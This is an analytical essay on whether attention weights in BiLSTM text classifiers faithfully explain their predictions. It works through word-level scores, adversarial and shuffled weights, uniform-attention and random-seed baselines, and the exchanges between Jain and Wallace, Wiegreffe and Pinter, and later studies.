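The predicted probability is ŷ = σ(z). Tutek and Šnajder used this identity to examine trained classifiers, and *Understanding Attention for Text Classification* (Sun and Lu, 2020) also derives it. If the output layer adds a constant, as Tutek and Šnajder's does, the identity still holds with that constant added to every z_t, because the weights sum to one.

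The word-level score z_t is the value the classifier would produce before the sigmoid if all its attention were on position t. It is separate from the attention score s_t, which comes from other parameters and determines the weight α_t. A position with a large weight adds nothing to z if its word-level score is zero.

Shuffling the attention weights or searching for new ones doesn't change the hidden states, so the word-level scores stay fixed. Both experiments only take a different average of the same T scores.

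### Counting the free dimensions

Suppose new weights β are to give exactly the same prediction as the original weights α, and let δ_t = β_t − α_t. The new weights must still sum to one, and the average must not change:

Σ_t δ_t = 0 and Σ_t δ_t z_t = 0

These are two linear equations in T unknowns, which leaves T − 2 degrees of freedom. An IMDb review of average length has 179 words, so it has 177 degrees of freedom. With three words, the possible weights form a triangle, and those that preserve the prediction form a line across it. If all the word-level scores are equal, the second equation follows from the first, and all possible weights give the same prediction.

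The weights must also be non-negative, but this does not reduce the number of dimensions. Softmax gives every position a weight above zero, so a small enough step in any free direction keeps all the weights positive. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument for transformers, which are networks built mainly from attention layers. It adds that the step may have to be very small if it takes weight from a position that has almost none.

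Brunner and colleagues require the new weights to reproduce the whole averaged vector, not just the prediction. For a text of T words and a vector of d numbers, this guarantees only T − d − 1 free dimensions. In Jain and Wallace's classifier the joined hidden state has 256 numbers, so the guarantee begins at 258 words, more than an average IMDb review contains. Alternative weights for a shorter review will usually produce a different averaged vector. The prediction can still stay the same because the output layer reduces that vector to one number. With K possible labels, the new weights have to preserve only K − 1 numbers, which leaves at least T − K free dimensions.

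Exact alternatives are also easy to construct. For any two positions i and j with z_i below z and z_j above it, putting a weight of (z_j − z)/(z_j − z_i) on position i and the rest on position j gives the original prediction, with zero weight on every other word. A long review may contain thousands of such pairs.

### How far the weights can move

The dimension count proves that alternative weightings exist, but not that they differ noticeably from the original. For example, two classifiers might give the invented five-word review "The dullest film this year" the same attention weights but different word-level scores.

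| | The | dullest | film | this | year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight (both) | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Word-level score, classifier A | −3 | −5 | −4.6 | −4.2 | −4.5 |
| Word-level score, classifier B | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In classifier A, the weighted average is −4.91, which the sigmoid turns into a 0.007 probability that the review is positive. Moving all the attention to "year" changes the average to −4.5 and the probability to 0.011. The JSD between the two sets of weights is about 0.63, close to the maximum of 0.69, but the prediction changes by only 0.004, which is within Jain and Wallace's tolerance of 0.01. Classifier B starts with an average of −4.5 and a probability of 0.011. The same move raises its average to 0 and its probability to 0.5, so it goes from a confident negative prediction to favoring neither label.

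Both classifiers have T − 2 = 3 free dimensions. But in B, an exact alternative must leave 0.90 of the weight on "dullest" and can only redistribute the remaining 0.10. Even with the tolerance of 0.01, the largest possible JSD is about 0.08 in B, compared with 0.64 in A. The number of free dimensions is therefore a poor guide to how misleading a heatmap might be.

The tolerance also matters a great deal in classifier A. Only "dullest" has a score below −4.91, so weights that reproduce the prediction exactly must keep at least 78% of the attention on it. The move to "year" stays within the tolerance because the sigmoid is almost flat at −4.91. A shift of 0.41 there changes the probability by 0.004, while the same shift from zero would change it from 0.50 to 0.60, ten times the tolerance. This flatness makes confident predictions easier to preserve, whatever the attention layer does.

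For random shuffles there is an exact formula. Over all reorderings of the weights, the standard deviation of z is

√(Σ_t (α_t − 1/T)²) × S

where S is the standard deviation of the word-level scores (with T − 1 in the denominator). The square root measures how uneven the weights are. It is zero for equal weights and approaches one when a single word in a long text holds everything. In the example it is 0.78 for both classifiers, but S is 0.76 in A and 2.24 in B. The median change in the prediction is about 0.004 in A and 0.45 in B.

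If shuffling hardly changes a prediction, the weights may be nearly even, the word-level scores may be similar, or the sigmoid may be flat in that region. Jain and Wallace addressed the first possibility when they sorted texts by their largest weight. The other two possibilities remain, and neither is a property of the attention weights.

### Word-level scores in trained classifiers

Tutek and Šnajder tested whether real classifiers are more like A or B by passing each hidden state through the output layer separately. This gives the probability the classifier would predict from that position alone. They averaged these probabilities over the words of correctly classified texts. A hidden state that favours neither label gives 0.5.

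For their ordinary BiLSTM with additive attention, the average was 0.887 on AG News, 0.811 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.712 on SST. They plotted one SST sentence word by word, and most positions gave nearly the same probability as the full prediction. These classifiers resemble A, at least on the shorter texts. The averages were only 0.625 on IMDb and 0.568 on Anemia, where many positions must be close to neutral or favour the wrong label. An average also doesn't show how the values are spread, since 0.71 could mean that most words are near 0.7, or that some are near 1 and the rest near 0.5.

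The lower figure for IMDb is compatible with the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found there. The search only has to find one other suitable position, or a pair on either side of the target, and a 179-word review can easily contain one or the other even if most of its hidden states are neutral.

Why would training put the verdict on a film into the hidden state at a word like "was"? The gradient of the training loss suggests an answer. Code the correct label y as +1 or −1. The usual loss is −ln σ(yz), and its derivative with respect to one word-level score is

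∂loss/∂z_t = −α_t y (1 − σ(yz))

Each training step therefore pushes the score at every position towards the text's label, in proportion to the weight there. Sun and Lu mainly analysed a classifier with no encoder, in which a word has the same score wherever it appears. Neutral words occur about equally often in positive and negative texts, so the pushes roughly cancel, and in their experiments these words ended up with scores around zero. In a BiLSTM, the hidden state at "was" differs between reviews, so the pushes no longer cancel, and the encoder can learn to make the score there negative in hostile reviews and positive in friendly ones. This extension to the BiLSTM is an inference, but it fits the measurements, and nothing in the training objective discourages such scores.

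Sun and Lu also showed that a classifier can do well with almost no help from its attention weights, even when no information passes between positions. They divided the attention scores by a constant before the softmax. A constant of 10,000 made the weights practically equal, yet accuracy was 79.6% on SST and 89.3% on IMDb, compared with 82.2% and 89.2% for a constant of 10. Words associated with one label acquired large word-level scores, so a plain average was enough to classify most texts.

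### Changing the hidden states

If similar word-level scores make a classifier insensitive to its weights, then training the encoder to produce more distinct hidden states should make it sensitive. Tutek and Šnajder tried this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

(δ/T) Σ_t ‖h_t − e_t‖²

Here e_t is the embedding of the word at position t, and δ is now a constant that sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty ties each hidden state to its own word, because any information from elsewhere in the text moves h_t away from e_t. The attention and output layers are unchanged. The table compares ordinary and tied classifiers with additive attention and gives F1 scores out of 100.

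| Dataset | Average per-word probability, ordinary / tied | F1 with trained weights, ordinary / tied | F1 lost by shuffling, ordinary / tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.712 / 0.586 | 84.2 / 83.5 | 5.0 / 18.0 |
| AG News | 0.887 / 0.615 | 95.9 / 95.0 | 3.9 / 14.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.811 / 0.577 | 90.9 / 91.4 | 14.1 / 43.2 |
| IMDb | 0.625 / 0.533 | 88.3 / 87.1 | 13.4 / 43.3 |
| Anemia | 0.568 / 0.531 | 92.4 / 91.3 | 22.4 / 27.6 |

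On every dataset, tying brought the average per-word probability closer to 0.5, and shuffling did more damage. That damage at least tripled on SST, AG News, 20 Newsgroups and IMDb, while F1 with the trained weights never fell by more than 1.2 points. Anemia changed least, and its hidden states were already the closest to neutral before tying. This is good evidence for Jain and Wallace's suspicion about the encoder, because Tutek and Šnajder changed how the encoder was trained and left the attention mechanism unchanged.

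Tutek and Šnajder attributed the problem to the encoder discarding information about the word at each position. Their other variants suggest that this is only part of the problem. In one, they appended the embedding e_t to the hidden state, so that no information about the word could be lost. Shuffling then lowered performance by 4.7 points on SST, 2.6 on AG News, 14.0 on IMDb and 22.2 on Anemia, about the same as or less than in the ordinary classifier. The drop grew substantially only on 20 Newsgroups, to 28.2 points. A classifier with the embedding appended can still spread the information behind its prediction over all positions and make little use of the embedding. Tying also restricts what a hidden state can carry from other words, and this restriction seems to be what makes the weights matter.

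Mohankumar and colleagues measured *conicity*, the average cosine between each hidden state in a text and the mean of them all. It is 1 if they all point the same way. In ordinary LSTM classifiers it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across tasks, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for random vectors of the same size. Adding conicity to the training loss as a penalty lowered it from 0.68 to 0.20 on SST and from 0.69 to 0.08 on IMDb. Accuracy on the single-text tasks stayed within about 2.5 points of the ordinary model's, but shuffling the weights now changed the outputs significantly. The share of attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews fell from 28.6% to 3.1%.

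Conicity is a less direct measure than the word-level scores. High conicity makes similar scores more likely but does not guarantee them, because only the component of a hidden state along θ affects the prediction. Two hidden states can be close together and still differ along θ, or be almost at right angles and have the same word-level score. A cosine of 0.68 also corresponds to an angle of about 47 degrees, so the hidden states can still differ a good deal.

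Unlike tying, adding LSTM layers reduced the damage from shuffling, on SST and AG News as well as on IMDb and 20 Newsgroups. Shuffling lowered the F1 of Tutek and Šnajder's ordinary classifier on SST by 5.0 points with one layer, 1.2 with two and 0.7 with three. On AG News, the losses were 3.9, 0.3 and 0.1 points. F1 with the trained weights barely changed on these two datasets, so the extra layers made the weights less important without making the classifier much better. This is likely because a second layer reads hidden states that already combine information from the whole text, and can further spread the information that decides the label. Tied classifiers with three layers still lost 13.9 points to shuffling on SST and 12.8 on AG News. Tutek and Šnajder did not retune their settings for the deeper networks, so these results are tentative.

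### Several sufficient positions

Word-level scores also help to explain why shuffling does so much more harm in tasks with two texts. In the basic classifier that Vashishth and colleagues used for question answering, the encoder reads the article without seeing the question. The right answer depends on the question, so the hidden states cannot all support it. Different positions have to support different answers, and the attention weights determine which answer the classifier gives. This seems a better explanation than theirs, which is that attention to a single text is only a gate. A gate can still matter a great deal, as it does in classifier B.

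The identity also gives the exact contribution of each position to a prediction, α_t z_t. In classifier A, "dullest" contributed −4.5 of the −4.91 total, or 92%, but moving the attention elsewhere would have changed almost nothing, because other positions would have supplied nearly the same output had they received the weight. Jain and Wallace count only the small effect of moving the attention against the heatmap. An ordinary heatmap does not show the contributions, since it shades by α_t and leaves out z_t.

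Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, describe such cases as causal overdetermination, where several causes are each enough to produce the effect. They suggest that this may be harmless in text classification, because a film review may contain several passages that would each justify a favourable verdict. They also propose making attention unique by removing the component of the weights that has no effect on the output. For a single output, though, this removes nearly everything of interest. The remaining weights are 1/T + c(z_t − z̄), where z̄ is the mean word-level score and c is the constant that reproduces the prediction. For classifier A, they are −0.16, 0.41, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.27. These numbers depend only on the word-level scores and the prediction, so any other weights that give the same prediction would leave the same five numbers.

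The overdetermination defence works if the text contains several passages that are each sufficient for the prediction. But a BiLSTM can also copy the effect of one damning phrase to every position in the review, producing many hidden states that are each sufficient. Changing the attention weights cannot distinguish these two cases, because it leaves the hidden states unchanged. Deleting the phrase and rerunning the encoder can distinguish them, because if the phrase was the only evidence, the word-level scores should change throughout the review, and so should the prediction.

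## The objection that the altered weights belong to no trained model

Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that very different attention weights can give the same prediction, but denied that weights imposed from outside are good evidence against the ones the attention layer computed.

The argument began when Pinter answered Jain and Wallace's paper in a blog post and Jain replied in another. Jain and Wiegreffe summarised both posts in their 2023 talk. Pinter argued that people mean many things by "explanation", including stories that justify a decision after the fact, and that rank correlation is not always a suitable test. Pinter's main complaint was that "counterfactual distributions are not counterfactual weights". "Weights" here means the parameters that the attention layer uses to compute its distribution, and Jain and Wallace had changed the distribution without changing those parameters.

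Jain conceded that the proper unit of analysis is the attention model rather than the heatmap, and that a prediction can have several valid causes. But this doesn't explain why papers show heatmaps for a handful of examples, and it leaves open whether attention shows which of those causes the model used.

Jain and Wallace then revised their paper, warning that adversarial weights "may be scored as unlikely under the attention module parameters". This understates the problem, because the search maximises distance from the weights the attention layer computed. They also accept that a prediction may have several plausible explanations. They would want the model to highlight all of them, but allow that others may be content with one that is sufficient. They still maintain that a heatmap cannot establish that the model made its prediction *because* it attended in that way.

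Wiegreffe and Pinter said the revision addressed some of the issues raised in the blog post, and their conference paper responds to the revised version.

### Weights that the attention layer did not compute

An attention layer with fixed parameters computes exactly one set of weights for a given text. The classifier will never move its attention from "waste" to "was" in the hostile film review, however many times it runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that detaching the weights from the attention layer degrades the model, because training fitted the layers to one another. Detaching them also removes the reason attention looked like an explanation, which was that the model had learned to attend to those words.

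The claim that detaching the weights degrades the classifier is hard to reconcile with the results. If it did, the classifier's predictions should change, but random shuffles often barely change them. Unfamiliar weights also cannot push the output layer to an extreme value, because any weighted average of the word-level scores lies between the lowest and highest scores.

Altered weights can also be informative even when they come from outside the trained model. Neither of the two invented classifiers that read "The dullest film this year" would put all its attention on "year". Moving all the attention there barely changes classifier A's prediction, because its word-level scores are all similar, but it leaves classifier B favouring neither label, because only "dullest" has a nonzero score. An experiment that can distinguish A from B reveals something about the trained model.

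Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that training links the layers, and a derivative shows how. Code the correct label y as +1 or −1, hold the hidden states fixed, and differentiate the usual loss with respect to the attention score at position t:

∂loss/∂s_t = −α_t y (1 − σ(yz)) (z_t − z)

Training therefore raises the attention score wherever the word-level score z_t favours the correct label more strongly than the current average z does, and lowers it elsewhere. This gives the original heatmap a meaning that a shuffled one lacks. But when the word-level scores are nearly equal, z_t − z is close to zero everywhere and the attention layer gets almost no training signal. Training pushes attention away from "year" about 16 times as strongly in B as in A. So when a classifier's predictions survive a change of weights because its word-level scores are similar, the link between its attention and its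 other layers is weak. Its weights may still not be arbitrary, because they may date from an earlier stage of training, when the scores differed more.

### A separate search for every text

The IMDb test set contains 4,356 reviews with an average of 179 words, or about 780,000 attention weights. The adversarial search can set the weights for each review independently, but an attention layer has to compute them all with the same W, v and b. It can give "was" a high weight in one negative review and a low weight in the next only if the two hidden states differ in a way that affects the scores computed with those parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter correctly conclude that Jain and Wallace never showed that an adversarial *model* exists.

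How much the objection matters depends on the claim. Showing that a classifier could have learned to attend elsewhere requires one set of parameters that works on all the texts. But one text is enough to show that a particular heatmap doesn't reflect what a particular prediction depended on.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also say the search succeeds because it can set every weight in a review and has to preserve only one number. This explanation doesn't apply to the shuffling experiment, which optimises nothing. It also suggests that the search should do best on the longest texts. The Diabetes summaries are about ten times as long as IMDb reviews, yet for the positive summaries the search found only weights that were fairly similar to the original ones.

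### An explanation or the only explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that people use attention as *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, and that the existence of another explanation does not make it false or meaningless. Whether this defence works depends on the kind of explanation. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) imagine a system that predicts rain because it represents the god of thunder as angry. An explanation that mentions the god is faithful to the system but implausible, while one about atmospheric pressure would be plausible but unfaithful. If an explanation only has to be plausible, it need not be the only one, and the way to evaluate it is to ask people, which Jain and Wallace did not do.

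But Jain and Wallace were asking about faithfulness, and for that purpose Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the demand for exclusivity. They write that if a model can produce several very different sets of weights for the same prediction, analysing attention does not reveal how the model gets from input to output. The point about exclusivity therefore adds little for faithful explanations. Their remaining requirement, that a model produce the alternative weights, repeats the complaint about detached weights.

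Jain and Wallace want a model that highlights every plausible explanation, but ordinary training does not ensure that a heatmap will cover all the evidence. In the derivative above, the factor α_t makes the gradient larger at whichever of two equally good positions already has more weight. A small early lead will therefore tend to grow, unless the two hidden states are so alike that the shared parameters move both scores together.

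### How much attention varies anyway

Jain and Wallace could compare their JSD values with the theoretical maximum of 0.69, but not with the JSD between the attention weights from two ordinary training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that without this baseline, a reader cannot judge how adversarial the weights are. If retraining from new random starting values produced a JSD of 0.5, adversarial weights with a JSD of 0.6 would be unremarkable.

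This gap is real, but filling it might not help defenders of heatmaps. If attention weights varied widely between training runs, the highlighted words would depend on the random seed while the prediction would not. A reader who asked why a review was classified as negative would then get different answers from different runs. Jain and Wiegreffe presented one possible reading of the 2019 results in which high variation between seeds counts against attention as a faithful explanation. Someone could still reply that the runs produced models that work differently, and that each heatmap is accurate for its own model.

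### What a heatmap of one text can show

Jain's questions deserve an answer, because Jain and Wiegreffe both wanted to explain individual predictions. They recalled that Jain had hoped to help curators find the relevant parts of a document. Wiegreffe had worked on assigning diagnostic codes to hospital notes, where the words "sustained a fall at home" support a code for home accidents. A person checking that code needs to know how the model handled that particular note, not just how the attention layer behaves in general.

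A heatmap accurately records one step in the computation, the averaging. Suppose two positions in a hostile review both have a word-level score of −5, and their attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1. They contribute −4.5 and −0.5 to a total of −5. Swapping the weights swaps the contributions but leaves the total unchanged, so the heatmap records a real difference in how the classifier arrived at −5. Attention can therefore show which of several sufficient hidden states the model used, provided the reader also has the word-level scores.

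Attention weights apply to vectors, and one vector can mix information from several words. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves describe a vector at the word "movie" that comes 80% from "movie" and 20% from "the" and "good". A large weight on that vector does not show whether "good" decided the prediction. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue more generally that attention weights reflect only one stage of the computation. Input saliency methods, which score each word by its effect on the output, typically follow the whole path from the word to the prediction. Bastings and Filippova therefore see no good reason for a model developer to use attention to find the most relevant words.

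A version of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies to saliency methods. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that erasing a word can produce an input unlike anything in the training data, and that the prediction may change for that reason rather than because the word was important. This is less of a concern with shuffled attention, because an artefact of this kind would be more likely to change a prediction than preserve it.

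### Two questions about the same weights

The two sides tested different claims, so evidence about one does not settle the other. Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and asked how the output depends on the attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter asked whether a trained model could attend elsewhere across a whole dataset and still make the same predictions.

In classifier B, the prediction collapses if attention is moved away from "dullest" while the hidden states stay fixed. Yet a second BiLSTM could learn to encode each review's verdict in the hidden state of its last word and attend there, making the same predictions with a very different heatmap. Conversely, the search for adversarial weights might succeed on every text separately even though no single attention layer could compute all the weights it found.

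Wiegreffe and Pinter went on to train models that attend elsewhere, with less extreme weights than the separate searches had produced. But a second model has its own hidden states, so its behavior is only indirect evidence about the first. Two doctors may reach the same diagnosis from different symptoms and both report their reasons truthfully. Wiegreffe and Pinter's own point, that another explanation does not make the given one false, applies here at least as well as it did to the detached weights. A trained rival proves that the task and the architecture do not force a model to attend where the original does. But intervening in the original model seems a more direct way to find out what one of its predictions depended on.

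### Changing attention and holding the rest constant

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, object to the altered weights on causal grounds. They use the philosopher James Woodward's account, in which a causal explanation must show how the outcome would have differed if the cause had been different. Showing this requires a *surgical* intervention, which changes the supposed cause and holds the other relevant variables constant. Grimsley and colleagues argue that such an intervention is impossible for attention, which is the last stage of a long series of calculations. They conclude that attention is by definition not a causal explanation, and they find the same argument implicit in Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint about severing the attention layer from the rest of the model.

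The premise seems to be false for the classifiers in this dispute. Their output depends only on the hidden states and the attention weights, and Jain and Wallace changed the weights while keeping every hidden state exactly the same. This intervention isolates attention because it detaches the weights from the rest of the model, which is what Wiegreffe and Pinter object to. Their own remedy, training another model, changes all the parameters together and so isolates attention much less well. Even if nobody could change attention in isolation, it would follow only that its causal role is unknown, not that it has none.

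Grimsley and colleagues add that altering selected weights does not change the output smoothly, especially in classification. That is true of the predicted label, which flips at a threshold. But Jain and Wallace measured the predicted probability, which is σ(Σ_t β_t z_t) for new weights β and varies smoothly with every weight.

The objection is stronger when the supposed cause is a word. Replacing a word can change every hidden state in a BiLSTM, and the attention weights along with them, so an experiment on the weights alone cannot isolate the word's effect. Grimsley and colleagues come close to making this point when they say that the relevant variables lie outside the attention layer. But this is a reason to intervene on the word and rerun the whole classifier, which anyone with the model can do. It doesn't make causal explanations of neural networks impossible.

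They argue more convincingly that an adversarial heatmap may look absurd and still correspond to a real causal relationship. The hidden state at "was" may encode the reviewer's verdict. Jain and Wallace's contrast between "waste" and "was" is striking largely because it treats each hidden state as if it represented only the word at that position.

### The joint talk of December 2023

Jain and Wiegreffe gave their talk in Singapore on 7 December 2023, in a session that *The Big Picture Workshop* (2023) had set aside for researchers with related lines of work. A co-organiser wrote in NLP News' *The Big Picture of AI Research* that the organisers had asked such speakers to consolidate their often conflicting contributions.

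Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that both teams had wanted faithful explanations of individual predictions, and that both had found adversarial attention, with varying success. They said that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the dataset and the model, and that different valid experiments can lead to different views. In LSTM networks, they wrote, attention "can serve as faithful explanation under certain conditions". This is closer to Wiegreffe and Pinter's position in 2019 than to the unqualified title of Jain and Wallace's paper.

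They also agreed that researchers must evaluate faithfulness and plausibility separately. Faithfulness is harder to evaluate because there is no known correct explanation to compare with, and researchers have to persuade their audience that the properties they test for are meaningful. They warned against careless analogies between machines and people, since attention is easy to compute and its heatmaps are satisfying to look at. They considered attention no longer very useful for explaining individual predictions of the general-purpose transformers that most researchers were studying by then, but still important for understanding how those models work.

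By then Jain and Wiegreffe had also collaborated on a way to build faithfulness into the model. Their system extracts an explanation by applying a threshold to the attention weights, then classifies the text.

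## Two baselines: uniform attention and other random seeds

Before training an adversarial model, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the classifiers needed attention and how much attention weights vary between ordinary training runs with different random seeds.

### Retraining with equal weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the classifier with every attention weight fixed at 1/T, in both training and testing. The encoder and the output layer still learn, but the output layer always receives the plain average of the hidden states. They argued that if learned attention does no better than this, there is no point in using its weights for any kind of explanation. The table gives their F1 scores.

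| Dataset | Learned attention | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

On SST, AG News and 20 Newsgroups, attention made little or no difference. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped AG News and 20 Newsgroups from their later experiments because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They concluded that altered weights are not evidence against attention in such cases. They kept SST, which they called borderline.

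These numbers give little reason to treat SST differently from 20 Newsgroups. The gap is 0.009 on SST and 0.008 on 20 Newsgroups, where the test set has only 334 posts, so 0.008 is about three extra errors. Gaps of this size could also come from the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices during training. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019; Rishabh Jain, not the Jain of Jain and Wallace) trained the same kind of BiLSTM from ten seeds on the other five datasets. The standard deviation of accuracy was 1.1 points on SST, 0.3 on AG News and 1.3 on IMDb. The IMDb gap of 2.3 points is therefore uncertain too, and Vashishth and colleagues found that retraining with equal weights lowered IMDb accuracy by only 0.8 points.

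The Anemia gap is much too large for the choice of seed to explain, since the standard deviation between seeds was 0.5 points. The Diabetes result is less clear than it looks, because the gap is only about twice the standard deviation. If both classifiers label about as many summaries positive as there really are, the F1 gap corresponds to about 44 extra errors among 1,614 summaries, or 2.7 points of accuracy, and the standard deviation between seeds was 1.4 points.

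The length of hospital summaries may explain why equal weights do the most harm there. If three words in a summary of 1,858 tokens reveal the diagnosis, their hidden states make up 0.16% of a plain average. Each entry of an LSTM's hidden state lies between −1 and 1, which limits how much three positions can contribute to a label's score. The encoder therefore has to copy the evidence to many other positions, which is presumably easier in a 19-word sentence.

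### Equal weights at test time only

The retrained baseline shows whether a classifier could have managed without learned attention, but not whether a classifier that did learn attention depends on it. Similarly, a right-handed person could have learned to write with the left hand, but would write badly if made to switch today.

Tutek and Šnajder trained BiLSTMs with attention as usual and imposed equal weights only at test time. The table compares the F1 they lost, averaged over five training runs, with the F1 lost in Wiegreffe and Pinter's retrained baseline. All figures are in points out of 100.

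| Dataset | Equal weights in training and testing | Equal weights at test time only (additive attention) | Equal weights at test time only (dot-product attention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| AG News | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.8 | 9.8 | 35.2 |
| IMDb | 2.3 | 10.0 | 18.6 |
| Anemia | 3.9 | 21.6 | 10.2 |

On the Diabetes dataset, F1 fell to 0 when Tutek and Šnajder imposed equal attention weights, whereas the classifier that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained with equal weights scored 0.706.

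On 20 Newsgroups, a classifier trained without attention can do almost as well as one trained with it, but the classifiers trained with attention lost 9.8 or 35.2 points without it at test time. Someone explaining a prediction by one of those classifiers can't ignore its attention weights just because another classifier would have managed without them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore dropped the dataset because of a property of the task, even though the heatmap describes a particular model. If they had chosen datasets by test-time losses, they would have had a better case for keeping 20 Newsgroups than for keeping SST.

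The two columns come from different research teams with slightly different classifiers, but Vashishth and colleagues made both measurements in one set-up and found the same pattern on longer texts. On IMDb, accuracy fell by 0.8 points with equal weights throughout and by 6.3 with equal weights only at test time. On Yelp reviews, the losses were 0.5 and 6.3 points. On SST they were 1.0 and 0.8, so the trained classifier relied on its attention no more than the task required. Vashishth and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that training a model with altered weights makes it more robust to them.

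The word-level scores suggest how imposing equal weights on a trained classifier can change its label. Suppose a 100-word post about hockey has a score of 6 at "goalie" and −0.2 everywhere else. With 0.9 of the attention on "goalie", the weighted average is 5.38, and the classifier gives hockey a probability of 0.995. Equal weights reduce the average to −0.14 and the probability to 0.47, which flips the label. A classifier trained with equal weights would not have learned these scores. Training pushes each word's score towards the correct label in proportion to its attention weight, so with equal weights it pushes all 100 scores equally. The encoder then learns to put evidence for hockey at many positions.

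The contrast is even sharper in translation. Vashishth and colleagues' recurrent translation model scored 31.3 on Multi30k, a set of English–German sentence pairs. It lost 10.4 points with equal weights in both training and testing, and 29.4, almost the whole score, with equal weights only at test time. But in their two-text classifiers, retraining with equal weights didn't make up for the loss of attention. Accuracy on SNLI fell by 41.8 points to 33.9%, about the same as after shuffling.

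*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) reports a similar experiment on transformers that separates the effect of learning attention from the effect of letting it vary with the input. Language models predicted text about as well as a standard transformer when the parameters that compute attention stayed at their random starting values. Their attention weights still varied with the input. A version with the same attention weights for every input could not form induction heads, which are circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it.

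Deeper encoders lose less from equal weights, as they do from shuffling. For Tutek and Šnajder's classifier on 20 Newsgroups, the loss at test time was 9.8 points with one LSTM layer, 0.9 with two and zero with three. If these preliminary results hold, Wiegreffe and Pinter's reason for dropping the dataset would apply to the three-layer model as well as to the task.

In the slides for their 2019 talk, Wiegreffe and Pinter listed three requirements for attention to be a faithful explanation, the first being that attention is necessary for good performance. This requirement is sensible, but it doesn't count against Jain and Wallace. If a classifier makes no use of where its attention falls, its heatmap doesn't explain its predictions, which is what they claimed. Researchers can still display heatmaps for such a classifier, and readers can't tell the difference. Leaving out datasets where attention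 isn't necessary therefore makes attention look like a better explanation than it would be for someone who used it without checking.

### Attention weights from other seeds

For their second baseline, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models with the same settings but different random seeds. For each text, they measured the JSD between these models' attention weights and the base model's. These values show how much attention normally varies between seeds, which gives a baseline for judging how far an adversary's weights are from the base model's.

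Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the largest JSD across random seeds for each text. This matches Jain and Wallace's measure, which is also a maximum, but it exaggerates how much two typical runs disagree. If each of eight models independently had a 10% chance of producing very different attention weights for a text, 57% of the texts would have at least one such model.

On SST, attention was "surprisingly robust" to the random seed, which Wiegreffe and Pinter took as support for keeping the dataset. But in the negative class of Diabetes, the summaries without a diabetes code, the weights were already relatively arbitrary across seeds. Wiegreffe and Pinter were therefore less impressed by the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those summaries.

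Madhyastha and Jain found the same contrast with relative entropy, another measure of the difference between two distributions, with SST at the low end of their datasets and Diabetes at the high end. Relative entropy has no upper limit and can be larger for longer texts, so it may exaggerate the contrast, but JSD doesn't have that problem. They also compared the top 20% of positions by attention and reported that, on average, 40% to 60% of them differed between seeds. About 80% would differ if the rankings were unrelated.

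Robustness is relative here. *SEAT* (2022) describes ordinary attention as unstable across seeds and proposes a modified form meant to be more stable. The modified form varied less than ordinary attention even on SST.

The two baselines therefore rank these datasets in opposite orders. Equal weights lowered F1 most on Diabetes, where attention to the negative texts was arbitrary, and very little on SST, where attention was stable. Stable weights may have little influence on the prediction. An SST classifier could attend to the same adjectives in every training run and still get most labels right with equal weights, because most of its hidden states already indicate the right label.

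### Classes with nothing to point to

Attention weights in the negative Diabetes summaries may be arbitrary because no words in them prove the absence of diabetes. If the words in these summaries all have similar scores, the attention layer learns its parameters mainly from other texts, and the weights it gives to words in a negative summary can depend on the parameters' random starting values. This explanation is an inference from the training gradient, but a later experiment on transformers supports it.

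Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, built a task from ten-word sentences in which they controlled the evidence for each class. In one version, sentences in one class contained the name "John" and those in the other contained "James". In the second version, they replaced "James" with a random word, so only the absence of "John" identified the second class. They fine-tuned 200 models per task with different seeds and selected 100 whose accuracy did not differ significantly. To explain the predictions, they used relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the layers and gives each word a share of it.

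When each class had its own name, the explanations were almost identical across seeds. Without "James", the average correlation between one model's explanation and the mean of the others fell to about 0.7 for the class with no marker. This is far above zero, possibly because the models gave somewhat more relevance to words at the beginning, at the end and around the replaced word. The correlation between two individual explanations is lower, because averaging removes much of the variation. If all pairs of explanations are equally correlated, a correlation of 0.7 with the mean implies about 0.5 between any two.

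Real texts can give lower values. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a French transformer 200 times to separate news articles from opinion pieces, starting from the same pretrained parameters and varying only the randomness of fine-tuning. They kept the 100 most accurate models, with accuracies from 95.4% to 96.6%, and again used relevance propagation. For two short news texts, the correlations between explanations from different models were 0.15 and 0.42. On one article, two models emphasised punctuation and conjunctions while a third emphasised words such as "parties" and "government", though all three classified it correctly.

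### What variation between seeds implies

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that high variation between seeds makes the adversarial attention weights less remarkable. This is correct for the negative Diabetes summaries, but it does not support reading the heatmap as an explanation. The predictions for these summaries barely depend on where the attention falls, and where it falls changes with the seed, so the original heatmap is just one of many that training could have produced.

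On SST, attention weights vary little between seeds, so the adversarial weights look more unusual because ordinary training does not produce them. The objection that they belong to no trained model is therefore strongest on this dataset.

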